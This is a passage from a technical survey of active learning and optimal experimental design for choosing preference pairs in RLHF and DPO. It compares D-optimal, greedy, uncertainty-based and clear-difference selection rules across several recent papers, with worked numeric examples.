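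The uniform grid has the advantage that researchers can change the target distribution without running a new survey. De la Cuesta and colleagues prefer to draw profiles from the target distribution in the first place, but they also show how to reweight uniform data afterwards. The researcher fits a model with interactions between pairs of attributes and averages its estimates over the target, which is less precise than sampling from the target directly. An RLHF team can reweight its pairs in the same way when the policy changes, but only towards responses that its sampler produced often enough to label.

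## Choosing pairs from a pool by optimal design

Once a team has generated its responses, it has a list of possible pairs and enough money to label some of them. It can compute the attribute difference $z$ for each pair, so it faces much the same problem as a conjoint researcher searching a candidate set. But the information in a pair, $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$, depends on the choice probability $p$, and therefore on the weights the team is trying to learn. With some methods, the team starts from a rough estimate of the weights, labels a batch of pairs, and improves the estimate before choosing the next batch. Other methods leave out the factor $p(1-p)$, so the team can choose every pair before labeling any.

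### One algorithm, step by step

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, work in batches. They use Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with 40,000 training prompts and ten responses to each. Their reward model is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 64 units. It takes an embedding of a prompt and response and returns a reward. Each round has six steps:

1. Draw 500 prompts at random. Ten responses give 45 pairs per prompt, or 22,500 in all. Keep a random 20,000 of these as candidates.
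2. Run each response through the current network and record the 64 numbers that enter its final layer. That layer only takes a weighted sum, so the reward is linear in these 64 features, and $z$ is the difference between two responses' features.
3. Use the current reward model to predict $p$ for each candidate pair, and compute $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$.
4. Choose a batch of 125 to 1,000 pairs whose total information has a large determinant.
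5. Label the batch and add it to the training data.
6. Retrain the whole network, which changes the 64 features as well as their weights.

Step 4 can't be done exactly, since there are about $10^{328}$ ways to choose 125 pairs from 20,000. Shen and colleagues use a shortcut. They imagine labelling all the candidates, which would give an information matrix $I_{\text{all}}$, and calculate how sensitive its determinant is to each pair. If $q_i$ is the weight on pair $i$, then

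$$\frac{\partial \log\det I_{\text{all}}}{\partial q_i} = p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i^\top I_{\text{all}}^{-1} z_i.$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is the $d(z)$ we used earlier to check whether a design is D-optimal. The algorithm ranks the pairs by this score and takes the highest.

The shortcut is fast, but it scores each pair separately, so it can fill a batch with pairs that give the same information. In the two-attribute example at $r = 0.9$, about 25 of 20,000 random pairs compare a short complete response with a long incomplete one, and $d(z)$ for these is 40. About 1,900 differ in a single attribute and score 10.5, while pairs of a long complete response and a short incomplete one score 2.1. The top 125 pairs would be the 25 rare ones and 100 that differ in one attribute. This batch is 57% as efficient as the designed study. The best batch from the same candidates would include about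 83 of the pairs that score 2.1 and reach 81%. With a batch of 25, the shortcut would choose only the rare kind, so the determinant would be zero.

Shen and colleagues also test a "past-aware" version, which adds the information from earlier batches to the matrix. This steers each batch away from directions that earlier batches covered, but pairs within a batch can still duplicate one another.

### Greedy selection

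The usual way to avoid such repetition is to choose one pair at a time. Let $A$ be the information from the pairs chosen so far, plus the small constant $\lambda$ on the diagonal. Adding a pair raises the log-determinant by

$$\log\!\big(1 + p(1-p)\, z^\top A^{-1} z\big).$$

Greedy selection picks the pair with the largest gain, updates $A$, and repeats. In the example it reaches 81%. After it has picked a few of the rare pairs, another rare pair adds less, and the common pairs become worth including.

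Greedy selection never reconsiders a choice, but a property called submodularity limits how much a poor early pick can harm the batch. The gain from any given pair shrinks or stays the same as the selection grows, because adding pairs can only increase $A$, which can only decrease $z^\top A^{-1} z$.

To see why this helps, let $F$ be the total gain of the best possible batch of $n$ pairs, and suppose greedy selection has reached a gain of $f$. Adding the whole best batch to the current selection would bring the gain to at least $F$. Because of diminishing returns, the $n$ pairs in that batch would have separate gains that sum to at least $F - f$, so at least one of them would gain $(F-f)/n$ or more. Greedy selection picks a pair at least that good. Each step therefore removes at least a fraction $1/n$ of the remaining gap, and after $n$ steps the gap is at most

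$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^n F \;\le\; \frac{F}{e}.$$

So greedy selection achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the best gain. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved this bound in 1978 for any submodular function that never decreases as the selection grows.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the 63% applies to a logarithm. If the best batch raised the information in every direction to 100 times $\lambda$, the guaranteed geometric average would be only $100^{0.63}$, or about 18, times $\lambda$, which is a D-efficiency of 18% relative to the best batch. The guarantee also assumes the predicted $p$'s are fixed, so it covers the choice of one batch under the current estimate but not a series of batches with retraining in between.

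### Eight rules compared

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules, counting random choice. Two were the D-optimal rules. The others were:

- maximising the determinant without the factor $p(1-p)$
- picking the pairs with predicted probabilities closest to 50%
- picking the pairs with the largest predicted reward difference
- a "coreset" rule, which looks for a small set of pairs that would train nearly the same model as the full set
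- BatchBALD, which looks for labels that would tell a Bayesian model most about its own parameters

They ran the comparison on the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets with three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B), using five random seeds for each run. The test set contained 500 responses to each of 2,000 new prompts. They measured how well the reward model ranked each prompt's responses and how good its top choice was.

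The two D-optimal rules learned faster than the rest, and their results varied less between runs. Doubling the number of prompts drawn per round, or the width of the network, made little difference. Both rules did better with smaller batches. Large batches may contain redundant pairs, which would explain this, but smaller batches also mean more frequent retraining, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Large labelling projects can't always use small batches. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that labellers work in parallel and that frequent updates to a large model are too expensive.

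In the experiment, an existing reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels and judged the results. The experiment showed that D-optimal selection helps a small network imitate a larger reward model, which may be easier than learning from people who disagree with one another.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Each round has 500 prompts and 5,000 responses. Letting labellers compare responses to different prompts raises the number of possible pairs from 22,500 to about 12.5 million. When Shen and colleagues allowed these cross-prompt comparisons, again keeping 20,000 candidates, learning became more efficient in most cases. All the rules benefited, and the one that favours predictions near 50% gained most.

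A cross-prompt comparison is harder for a labeller than a comparison within one prompt. Suppose one answer is a correct but dull explanation of a tax form, and the other is a fairly funny limerick. The labeller has to judge how well each answers its own prompt, put both judgements on the same scale, and decide whether a decent answer to a hard question beats an excellent answer to an easy one. Two careful labellers could agree on how good each answer is and still choose differently.

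This difficulty doesn't arise in the experiment, because the reward model gives every response a score and the algorithm compares the scores. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that cross-prompt labels make sense only if human judgements also come from a single scale. They argue that this is plausible for similar prompts, such as two that differ by one word, but that the reward might change too sharply between prompts for labels on one to help with another.

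Cross-prompt comparisons also change what a team can identify. The part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels when both answers share that prompt. When the prompts differ, some of the information in each label is about which prompts get higher rewards, which doesn't affect the best policy. However, the team can compare formal with informal answers even if every work prompt gets a formal answer and every casual prompt an informal one. Those answers also differ in topic, so the label may reflect topic or formality. Since the tests ranked responses to the same prompt, the benefits outweighed the loss of information for the simulated labeller.

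### Fixing the design before any label

In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) have people rank all the answers to a question, so their algorithm, Dope, chooses questions instead of pairs. The information from a ranking depends on the differences between every two answers in the list. They extend the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem to this case, showing that the mix of lists with the largest determinant also minimises the largest prediction variance over all lists. With $K$ weights, some optimal design uses at most $K(K+1)/2$ lists, which is 666 lists for 36 weights, even if millions of questions are available.

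In one example from the paper, choosing questions uniformly does badly. Every list but the last offers the same comparison, and only the last provides any information about one of the features. With 2,000 lists, uniform choice would pick the last list about once in 2,000 rankings, while the optimal design would pick it regularly.

In experiments with 2,000 questions from each of two real datasets, Dope needed less than a third as many rankings as the best alternative. On the Nectar dataset, with five answers per question, Dope did as well with 150 rankings as the best alternative did with 500. On Anthropic's data, with two answers per question, it did as well with 300 as the best alternative did with 1,000. But the researchers simulated the rankings from a model with the same features they then used for estimation, so the linear model was exactly right.

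Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, choose pairs of responses to the same prompt. They also fix the design in advance, arguing that it is impractical to wait for each label before choosing the next pair. Their method, ODPO, starts with equal weight on every pair in the pool and repeatedly shifts some weight to the pair with the most uncertain predicted reward difference. It then selects pairs in proportion to their final weights, so labellers may see a pair with a large weight several times.

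Scheid and colleagues designed ODPO to keep simple regret small for the worst prompt. The regret for a prompt is how much worse the fitted model's highest-scoring response is than the best response in the pool. They prove an upper bound on ODPO's regret and show that no method can beat that bound in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

Both methods leave out $p(1-p)$, and Liu and colleagues object that the resulting designs may not be optimal. The possible loss depends on how much rewards vary. Scheid and colleagues assume that the feature vectors and the weight vector have length at most 1, so two rewards differ by at most 2. Then $p$ lies between 12% and 88%, and $p(1-p)$ lies between 0.105 and 0.25. A design that ignores $p(1-p)$ therefore has a D-efficiency of at least $0.105/0.25$, or 42%, relative to the best design. If some pairs have near-certain winners,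 the loss can be much larger.

### Updating after each label

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proposes an adaptive method called APO. After every label, APO refits the weights and computes the information matrix $H$ from the pairs labelled so far. It then labels the pair with the largest uncertainty, $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$, across all prompts. Choosing the prompt as well as the pair is meant to reduce uncertainty everywhere, so that the final policy does well on all prompts. The uncertainty score does not include the candidate pair's own $p(1-p)$, so APO may choose a pair whose winner is almost certain.

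Liu and colleagues include that factor. They select pairs greedily by log-determinant, refit the weights as labels come in, and prove that the design approaches the D-optimal one as the number of labels grows. They tested the method in a simulation with five features, choosing 1,000 pairs from 10,000 candidates. If we take the fifth root of the determinants they report, random choice was about 18% as efficient as their rule, APO about 68%, and a design that leaves out $p(1-p)$ about 62%. All four methods assigned labellers at random.

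Their full method chooses the labeller too. Each labeller has a consistency parameter $b$, which can differ between topics, and picks the first response with probability $\sigma(b\,w^\top z)$. The information in the label is then

$$b^2\, p(1-p)\, zz^\top.$$

Liu and colleagues point out that the most consistent labeller isn't always the most informative, because greater consistency increases $b^2$ but also pushes $p$ towards 0 or 1. For a given pair, the information is largest when the labeller picks the better response about 92% of the time. If the rewards differ by 1.2, a labeller with $b = 2$ does this. A labeller with $b = 4$ picks the better response over 99% of the time and gives less than half as much information, because it is hard to learn from such predictable labels how much better that response is.

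### Designs for DPO

The methods so far learn a reward model, but DPO doesn't train one. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, treat the last layer of the policy as linear and keep the rest fixed. The log-odds of each label are then linear in the last-layer weights, apart from a known term for the reference policy, so D-optimal selection works much as before. One version of their algorithm chooses which pairs to label. Another chooses which labelled pairs to train on, for teams short of computing power rather than labellers.

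With $K$ features and $n$ labels, they prove that the error in the predicted log-odds shrinks in proportion to $K/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors. They allow only one label per prompt, which is realistic but rules out labeling an informative pair again. To compensate, they assume that the prompts and responses are sufficiently diverse, which may not be true when a team samples from a single policy.

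*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) does not use a linear reward. It replaces $z$ with the difference between the two responses' implicit-reward gradients, as Han and colleagues do in their trace criterion. A full gradient has one entry per model parameter, so *ActiveDPO* computes gradients only for a small set of added weights and compresses each one to 8,192 numbers by random projection. It then picks the pair whose gradient difference is most unlike those already chosen, and updates the matrix after every pick.

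In each round, the latest model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and ActiveDPO chose 50 of the 3,000 resulting pairs. Lin and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B on summarisation and long-form question answering. ActiveDPO generally led to higher rewards than random choice, APO and a rule of thumb based on the model's predictions, but the final rewards were similar for Llama 2 on summarisation. The comparison with APO is not quite fair, because APO kept its original responses while ActiveDPO got new ones each round. A reward model trained on human preferences again supplied both the labels and the final scores.

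The methods differ in what a team gets to choose and in what the theory promises:

| Method | What it chooses | When | Target | What the theory shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Batches of pairs | After each batch | Determinant for the last layer | No error bound |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Lists to rank | Before any label | Largest prediction error for a list | Squared error falls roughly as $K^2/n$ |
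| Scheid and colleagues | Pairs | Before any label | Regret on the worst prompt | Best possible in the worst case, up to constants and logs |
| Das and colleagues | Prompts and pairs | After each label | Largest uncertainty | Policy close to the best |
| Liu and colleagues | Pairs and labellers | After each label or batch | Determinant | D-optimal as labels increase |
| Kveton and colleagues | Prompts with two responses | During or after labelling | Error in DPO's log-odds | Error falls roughly as $K/\sqrt{n}$ |
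| Lin and colleagues | Pairs from fresh samples | After each batch | Uncertainty in the implicit reward | Error bound for very wide networks |

### A test with people's own ratings

Liu and colleagues also used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated language models' answers. They turned the ratings into 42,306 comparisons, used the 3,072 numbers from the last layer of Gemma 7B as features, and gave each method 5,000 labels. Each method's fitted reward model then picked one of the two to four answers to each question. The table shows the average human rating of these picks.

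| Selection rule | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimal pairs and labellers | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| D-optimal labellers, random pairs | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Random pairs and labellers | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Design without $p(1-p)$, random labellers | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| D-optimal pairs, random labellers | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| APO, random labellers | 66.2 | 66.1 |

Choosing pairs and labellers together did best, but choosing only the pairs did worse than choosing neither. The same rule also scored below random choice on five of nine outside tests of reward-model accuracy with batches of 50, and on all nine with batches of 100.

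Repetition may be part of the reason, because this batch version takes the top 50 or 100 pairs from a single ranking, but it can't be the whole reason, since the winning method builds its batches the same way. That method also relies on estimates of how consistent different groups of labellers are, which Liu and colleagues obtained from preference data beforehand. A team without such data would have to collect it first. The result should make us cautious about the large savings in simulations, where the reward model has the right form and the labels follow the assumed noise.

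### When the model is wrong

The bounds for linear rewards assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. If it isn't, an optimal design can make the mistake harder to detect. In the two-attribute example, every pair in the designed study differs in both length and completeness, so the pairs give no information about an interaction between the two. The study estimates the two separate weights as precisely as possible, but it can't show whether completeness matters more in long answers.

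Random pairs at $r = 0.9$ are much less efficient, but nearly a tenth of them differ in only one attribute, and those pairs give information about the interaction. A D-optimal rule does not favor such pairs unless the model includes an interaction. A team can guard against an omitted interaction by adding features to the model or by spending part of its budget on random pairs. Both reduce precision if the simpler model was right.

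Changing the criterion doesn't remove this problem. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) replaces D- and G-optimality with an objective for which the number of labels needed depends on the particular learning problem, but the quality of the pairs chosen under any such objective still depends on the model that defines it.

### Is an embedding direction an attribute?

A researcher can name and set a conjoint attribute, and a respondent can see it, but none of this need be true of a direction in an embedding. Some directions may track length or politeness, while others may reflect the topic, the formatting or accidents of the model's training. D-optimality counts information about all of them, including any that don't affect people's preferences, so labels may be wasted on pairs that are unusual in ways people don't care about.

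This matters less if a team only wants to predict preferences. A reward model can predict that people will prefer a short, complete answer without having a separate weight for completeness. A team that wants to know how much people value completeness needs a way to recognise completeness in the text, and the embedding doesn't supply one.

The scale of the embedding can also favour certain attributes. Lin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the size of a text's gradient depends on the text's length, which would bias selection by length. Their paper describes the bias as favouring shorter responses in one passage and longer responses in another. They rescale every gradient to unit norm before comparing them. This improved results on question answering but made little difference on summarisation, where the responses vary less in length.

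The embedding also changes whenever a team retrains more than the last layer. Pairs that looked different before retraining may look alike afterward, so the team has to recompute the information from its old labels using the new features. The past-aware rule and ActiveDPO both do this. It takes computing time but no new labels. A proof that assumes fixed features doesn't cover several rounds of this retraining.

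Retraining can also hide a gap in the data. Suppose the early labelled pairs almost always match a long complete answer with a short incomplete one. The network can predict these labels with a single feature that adds length and completeness. A short complete answer and a long incomplete one then have about the same value on that feature, so their $z$ is close to zero and the selection rule gives the pair low priority. Yet a label for this pair would reveal that the network had merged the two attributes. Shen and colleagues list dependence on an informative embedding among their method's limitations. Measuring variety in the original embedding, or labelling some random pairs in every round, would reduce the risk.

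A set of pairs that is optimal for one model's features may be a poor choice for another's. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B on two separate sets of examples and then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that produced the highest win rate for one version produced the lowest for the other.

### The best pairs in a limited pool

All the guarantees here assume a fixed pool. Scheid and colleagues measure regret against the best response in the pool, so a method can have no regret even if the pool lacks the kind of answer people want most. Likewise, the 63% guarantee for greedy selection is relative to the best batch of available pairs.

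Even the best batch from a pool can be much less efficient than a free grid. With 20,000 random candidate pairs again, but a correlation of 0.999 between length and completeness, about 20 pairs would differ in a single attribute, and most likely none would compare a short complete answer with a long incomplete one. The best batch of 125 would use all 20 and fill the remaining places with common pairs. It would be 100% efficient relative to the pool, but 38% efficient relative to the designed study. A random batch would be 2% efficient relative to the designed study, so selection is still well worth doing, but no selection rule could exceed 38% with this pool.

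## Close calls, clear differences and random pairs

D-optimal selection needs a feature vector for every response and a running matrix of past information. Many teams use a simpler rule based only on predicted rewards. Some label close calls, where either response might win, and others label pairs in which one response is clearly better. Conjoint researchers have traditionally recommended close calls, while several recent RLHF pipelines favour clear differences. Both kinds of rule should be compared with random pairs, which need no reward predictions, because in some experiments the rules do no better.

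### Utility balance in conjoint studies

Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, argued for close calls. Researchers had usually built choice designs as if all the weights were zero. That makes every pair a tie, so $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 everywhere and has no effect on which design looks best. With reasonable guesses at the weights, a researcher can see which pairs are lopsided and fix them by swapping or relabelling attribute levels. In the laptop study, comparing a fast, cheap laptop with a slow, expensive one tells the researcher little, but swapping the two prices makes the question useful.

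Huber and Zwerina applied this procedure to five designs and found that a study needed 10–50% fewer respondents to reach the same level of error. The gains shrank when the guesses were badly wrong but were still substantial.

Later criticism focused on programs that balance utility using the respondent's own earlier answers. In *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, Hauser and Toubia (2005) studied adaptive conjoint analysis, a popular Sawtooth Software product. Respondents rate on a numerical scale how strongly they prefer one option to the other. After each answer, the program updates its estimates and looks for a new pair with nearly equal estimated utilities.

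A small example shows how this distorts the weights. Suppose one feature is worth 20 and another is worth 10, and the program first compares the two. The true difference is 10, but the respondent's answer is equally likely to be 15 too high or 15 too low. The program then measures whichever feature now looks less valuable, because that comparison looks closer to even. We assume this second answer is exact.

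- If the first answer is 25, the second feature looks less valuable. The program measures it correctly as 10 and infers that the first is worth 35.
- If the first answer is −5, the first feature looks less valuable. The program measures it correctly as 20 and infers that the second is worth 25.

The average estimates are 27.5 and 17.5. Both are 7.5 too high, an error of 38% for the larger weight and 75% for the smaller. Both averages would have been right if the program had always measured the same feature second.

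Hauser and Toubia call this a winner's curse, after the auction bidder who wins because they overestimated the prize. A pair often looks closest to even because of an error in the estimates. In their simulation with ten features, the program overestimated the smallest weight by 18% and the largest by 12%. Among real respondents, the weights were on average about 40% larger in the group given adaptive questions than in the group given a fixed orthogonal design. That comparison is only suggestive, because the groups were small and may have differed in other ways.

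The criticism doesn't apply to a fixed design based on a pilot study. It also concerns numerical answers, and Hauser and Toubia suggest choice questions as one remedy. An RLHF team that repeatedly picks pairs with predictions near 50% collects choices, so it may avoid the bias in the weights. But the selected pairs will probably still be less even than predicted.

### Even pairs that carry no information

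The linear reward model predicts 50% whenever $w^\top z = 0$. This can happen because the two responses are nearly identical, so $z$ is close to zero, or because each response is much better in some respect and the advantages cancel.

Take the two-attribute example with equal positive weights on length and completeness. A long incomplete response against a short complete one has $z = (2,-2)$, and a pair of near-duplicates might have $z = (0.1,-0.1)$. Labellers would split evenly on both, and $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for both. The information in each comparison is

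$$\frac14\begin{pmatrix}4&-4\\-4&4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac14\begin{pmatrix}0.01&-0.01\\-0.01&0.01\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{400}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

It would take 400 labels on near-duplicates to match one label on the trade-off.

Ties in a conjoint grid are mostly trade-offs, because the levels are far apart and the design leaves out pairs of identical profiles. Trade-offs can be a much smaller share of the ties among random pairs from a response pool. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, 45% of random pairs matched on both attributes and one in 800 was a trade-off, so only about one tie in 360 was a trade-off. The other ties matched on both attributes, so people's judgments of them provide no useful information.

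Some prompts produce almost nothing but close calls. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) contrast two questions. Asking the model whether it is an AI assistant gets small variations on "yes", so labellers would be close to indifferent between any two answers. Asking how to hack a computer may get anything from instructions to a refusal.

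A common rule called uncertainty sampling picks the pairs with predictions closest to 50%. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, by Yao Zhao and Kwang-Sung Jun, includes a simulation that shows how this can go wrong. The simulation used 100 pairs with 15 features. In 60 of them, the attribute differences had length 1 and varied directions, with reward gaps of 0.61 to 1. The other 40 had differences of length 0.15, with gaps below 0.1, and they shared a single direction apart from the one that determined the reward. Uncertainty sampling used its labels on those 40. Their short differences made $zz^\top$ about 44 times smaller than for the other pairs, and they covered almost none of the 15 directions. After 20,000 labels, uncertainty sampling had settled the winners of far fewer pairs than any other method, including random choice.

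### How large should the reward gap be?

Even without near-duplicates, a tie isn't generally the most informative comparison. Suppose two responses differ in a single attribute by an amount $x$ that we can set freely, and the attribute has weight $w$. The reward gap is $u = wx$, and the information about $w$ is

$$x^2\,p(1-p) = \frac{1}{w^2}\; u^2\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big).$$

Increasing the gap raises $u^2$ but lowers $p(1-p)$. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

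$$\frac{2}{u} + 1 - 2\sigma(u) = 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad u\,\big(2\sigma(u)-1\big) = 2.$$

The solution is $u \approx 2.4$, at which labellers pick the better response about 92% of the time. (This is also why the most informative labeller in Liu and colleagues' model chose the better response 92% of the time, since consistency multiplies the gap just as $x$ does.)

| Reward gap | Better response wins | $p(1-p)$ | Information relative to the best gap |
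|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 13% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 45% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 100% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 64% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 20% |

Below 2.4, a larger gap is always better, so if the pool has only small gaps along this attribute, the team should take the largest one.

Utility balance makes more sense when there are more weights to estimate. Suppose that $K-1$ attributes have two levels each in a balanced design, and the researcher adjusts a final attribute, such as price, so that every pair has the same gap $u$ in one direction or the other. The determinant of the information matrix is then proportional to $u^2[\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))]^K$, and the best gap satisfies

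$$u\,\big(2\sigma(u)-1\big) = \frac{2}{K}.$$

The better option should win 82% of the time with two weights, 74% with four and 67% with eight. Only the direction of $w$ itself needs a reward gap, and all the others benefit from a high $p(1-p)$. As the number of weights grows, the ideal gap shrinks towards zero.

It never reaches zero, though, because a design made up entirely of exact ties has $w^\top z = 0$ for every pair and leaves the direction of $w$ unidentified. In the two-attribute example, weights of 1 and 1 and weights of 3 and 3 both predict a tie for every such pair. The labels would show that people value length and completeness equally but not how strongly, and the strength matters for KL-penalised training.

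Shen and colleagues also favour moderate reward differences for training reward models.

### The case for uncertain winners

Zhao and Jun prefer pairs whose winner is still in doubt, but their rule is more careful than uncertainty sampling. They aim to predict the right winner for every pair in a fixed set. Suppose the estimates put one pair's reward gap between 1 and 5, and another's between −0.1 and 0.3. A G-optimal design would put more effort into narrowing the first interval because it is much wider. But the first pair's winner is already clear, while the second pair's is still in doubt because its interval includes zero.

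They therefore divide the uncertainty by the size of the gap. With $M$ for the average information under a design $D$, the objective is

$$\min_D\; \max_z\; \frac{\sqrt{z^\top M^{-1} z}}{|w^\top z|}.$$

The numerator alone would give a G-optimal design. With the denominator, a pair with half the reward gap needs a prediction twice as precise, which takes four times as much information.

The weights $w$ are unknown, so the algorithm estimates them in rounds. After each estimate, it removes pairs whose predicted gap is large enough to settle the winner and designs the next round for the pairs that remain. At the end, it collects a fresh label for every comparison it chose and fits the final weights to those labels alone. This step is necessary because the proof assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the labels used for the final fit. That dependence caused the bias in adaptive conjoint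 analysis.

Collecting all the labels twice is expensive, and Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler greedy rule. If $c(z)$ is half the width of the confidence interval for a pair's reward gap, the rule picks the pair with the largest

$$c(z) - |\hat w^\top z|.$$

Suppose each of 100 pairs varies a different attribute, 99 of the attributes have a weight of 1, and the last has a weight of 0.1. APO, which picks the pair with the greatest uncertainty, spreads its labels almost evenly across the pairs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about $100/0.1^2$, or 10,000, labels to identify the winner of every pair. The greedy rule stops labeling each easy pair once its winner is clear, so it needs about $100 + 1/0.1^2$, or 200, labels.

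This rule also gives near-duplicates low priority at first. Halving $z$ halves both the interval and the predicted gap, and therefore the score. Near-duplicates get top priority only once the winners of more distinct pairs are clear.

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using fixed embeddings from Gemma 2 and a linear reward. Over 50 runs, the reward model predicted held-out human labels better when trained on the greedy rule's pairs than on pairs chosen at random or by four other rules. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. In another test, each fitted reward model chose the best of eight responses to a new prompt, and two larger reward models scored its choice. The greedy rule did better on average than all five alternatives, although some of the confidence intervals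 included zero.

The drawback of this goal is that all mistakes count equally. In the design objective, shrinking $z$ scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so a pair of near-duplicates counts as much as a pair with large differences in the same direction. But picking the wrong winner barely harms a policy if the rewards differ by 0.01, and harms it a lot if they differ by 5. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that ranks all responses correctly, which is reasonable if a team will reuse the model. They leave open how much the policy improves when the ranking does.

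### The case for clear differences

In 2025, Geng and colleagues proposed the delta learning hypothesis. As Melikidze and colleagues summarise it, the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is. This is why each of Olmo 3's comparison pairs has one response from a large Qwen model and one from a small one.

This is consistent with the information formula, even though the formula assigns little information to comparisons with obvious winners. The formula measures how precisely labels determine the weights when the estimates are already close to the truth. In DPO, however, the policy and the reference are initially identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the predicted probability is 50% for every pair, however obvious the winner.

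We saw earlier that a label changes the weights in proportion to $(c-p)z$. For DPO, the gradient $g$ replaces $z$, and at the start of training the predicted probability is one half. If the preferred response truly wins with probability $p$, the average push from a label is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c - \tfrac12\big]\,g = \big(p - \tfrac12\big)\,g.$$

The average push is $0.10g$ for a pair that labellers would split 60–40, and $0.49g$ for a 99–1 pair. Labels on the close call are also noisier. For pairs with the same $g$, the average push reaches twice its standard error after 96 labels at 60% agreement, but after only two at 92%. So clear differences are a good choice for a team that has few labels and mainly needs to move its policy in the right direction.

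When one response is much better than another, it usually wins on most attributes, as a long, complete response does against a short, incomplete one. We can estimate only the sum of the weights on length and completeness if we use such pairs alone, and only the difference between those weights if we use ties between long, incomplete responses and short, complete ones.

Guo and colleagues found support for clear differences at the level of prompts. They define a prompt's preference variance as the variance of the predicted preference probability $p$ across pairs of sampled responses. Since swapping two responses turns $p$ into $1-p$, the average is one half, and

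$$\text{preference variance} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p-\tfrac12)^2\big] = \tfrac14 - \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big].$$

Choosing prompts with a high preference variance is therefore the same as choosing prompts where the average $p(1-p)$ is low, the opposite of utility balance. In DPO experiments on four datasets, these prompts gave better results than random or low-variance prompts. On UltraFeedback with its original labels, training on the top 10% of prompts worked better than training on the whole dataset.

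Guo and colleagues also prove that the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance under the current policy. This can't hold for arbitrary labels, because that variance is zero for every prompt at the start of training, yet informative labels change the policy. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem because they estimate the variance with a separate reward model, which can tell good responses from bad ones before training begins.

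### Nine ways to choose from 30 models

ActiveUltraFeedback, Melikidze and colleagues' pipeline, allows a more direct comparison of the two approaches. For each prompt, 30 models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters each write a response. A set of small neural networks then predicts each response's reward from the frozen embeddings of an existing reward model. The average prediction is the estimate, and disagreement between the networks indicates how uncertain it is. A selection rule picks one pair per prompt, a judge labels it, and the networks retrain after every 64 prompts.

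The judge, Qwen 3 235B, rated each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average won. To avoid frequent ties, the researchers used the probabilities the judge assigned to the five possible ratings instead of a single rating.

To see how the rules differ, suppose that the networks make these predictions for four responses:

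| Response | Predicted reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.5 to 3.1 |
| C | 0.5 | −1.0 to 2.0 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.2 to −0.8 |

InfoMax picks the pair whose preference probability is most uncertain. Here that is C and D, because C could be about as bad as D or much better, so the probability that C wins could be anywhere from 45% to 96%.

Double Thompson sampling draws a random reward for each response from its plausible range and picks the response with the highest draw. It then repeats the draws until a different response has the highest draw. Here it always compares A with B, since neither C nor D can beat them. The method comes from research on duelling bandits, which aims to find the best option through pairwise comparisons without wasting many on poor options.

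Melikidze and colleagues' own rules select pairs that differ in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) picks the response with the highest reward in one set of random draws and the response with the lowest reward in another. It would choose A or B as the better response, and D as the worse one about 98% of the time. DeltaUCB makes no random draws. It picks the pair with the highest plausible probability that one response beats the other, which is A against D.

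The researchers also tested DeltaQwen, a fixed rule that always pairs the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with the 0.6-billion-parameter one, along with random pairs, the original UltraFeedback rule and a few others. They used each dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model in percentage points. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, and RewardBench 2 tests how well a reward model recognises better responses. The last two columns show the judge's average scores for the winners and losers.

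| Rule | DPO benchmarks | RewardBench 2 | Winner's score | Loser's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | +4.6 | +27.8 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| UltraFeedback rule | +3.6 | +28.7 | 4.75 | 3.81 |
| Best against worst | +11.1 | +31.8 | 4.93 | 1.61 |
| InfoMax | +1.6 | +29.7 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +2.3 | +22.4 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| DRTS | +12.7 | +31.2 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
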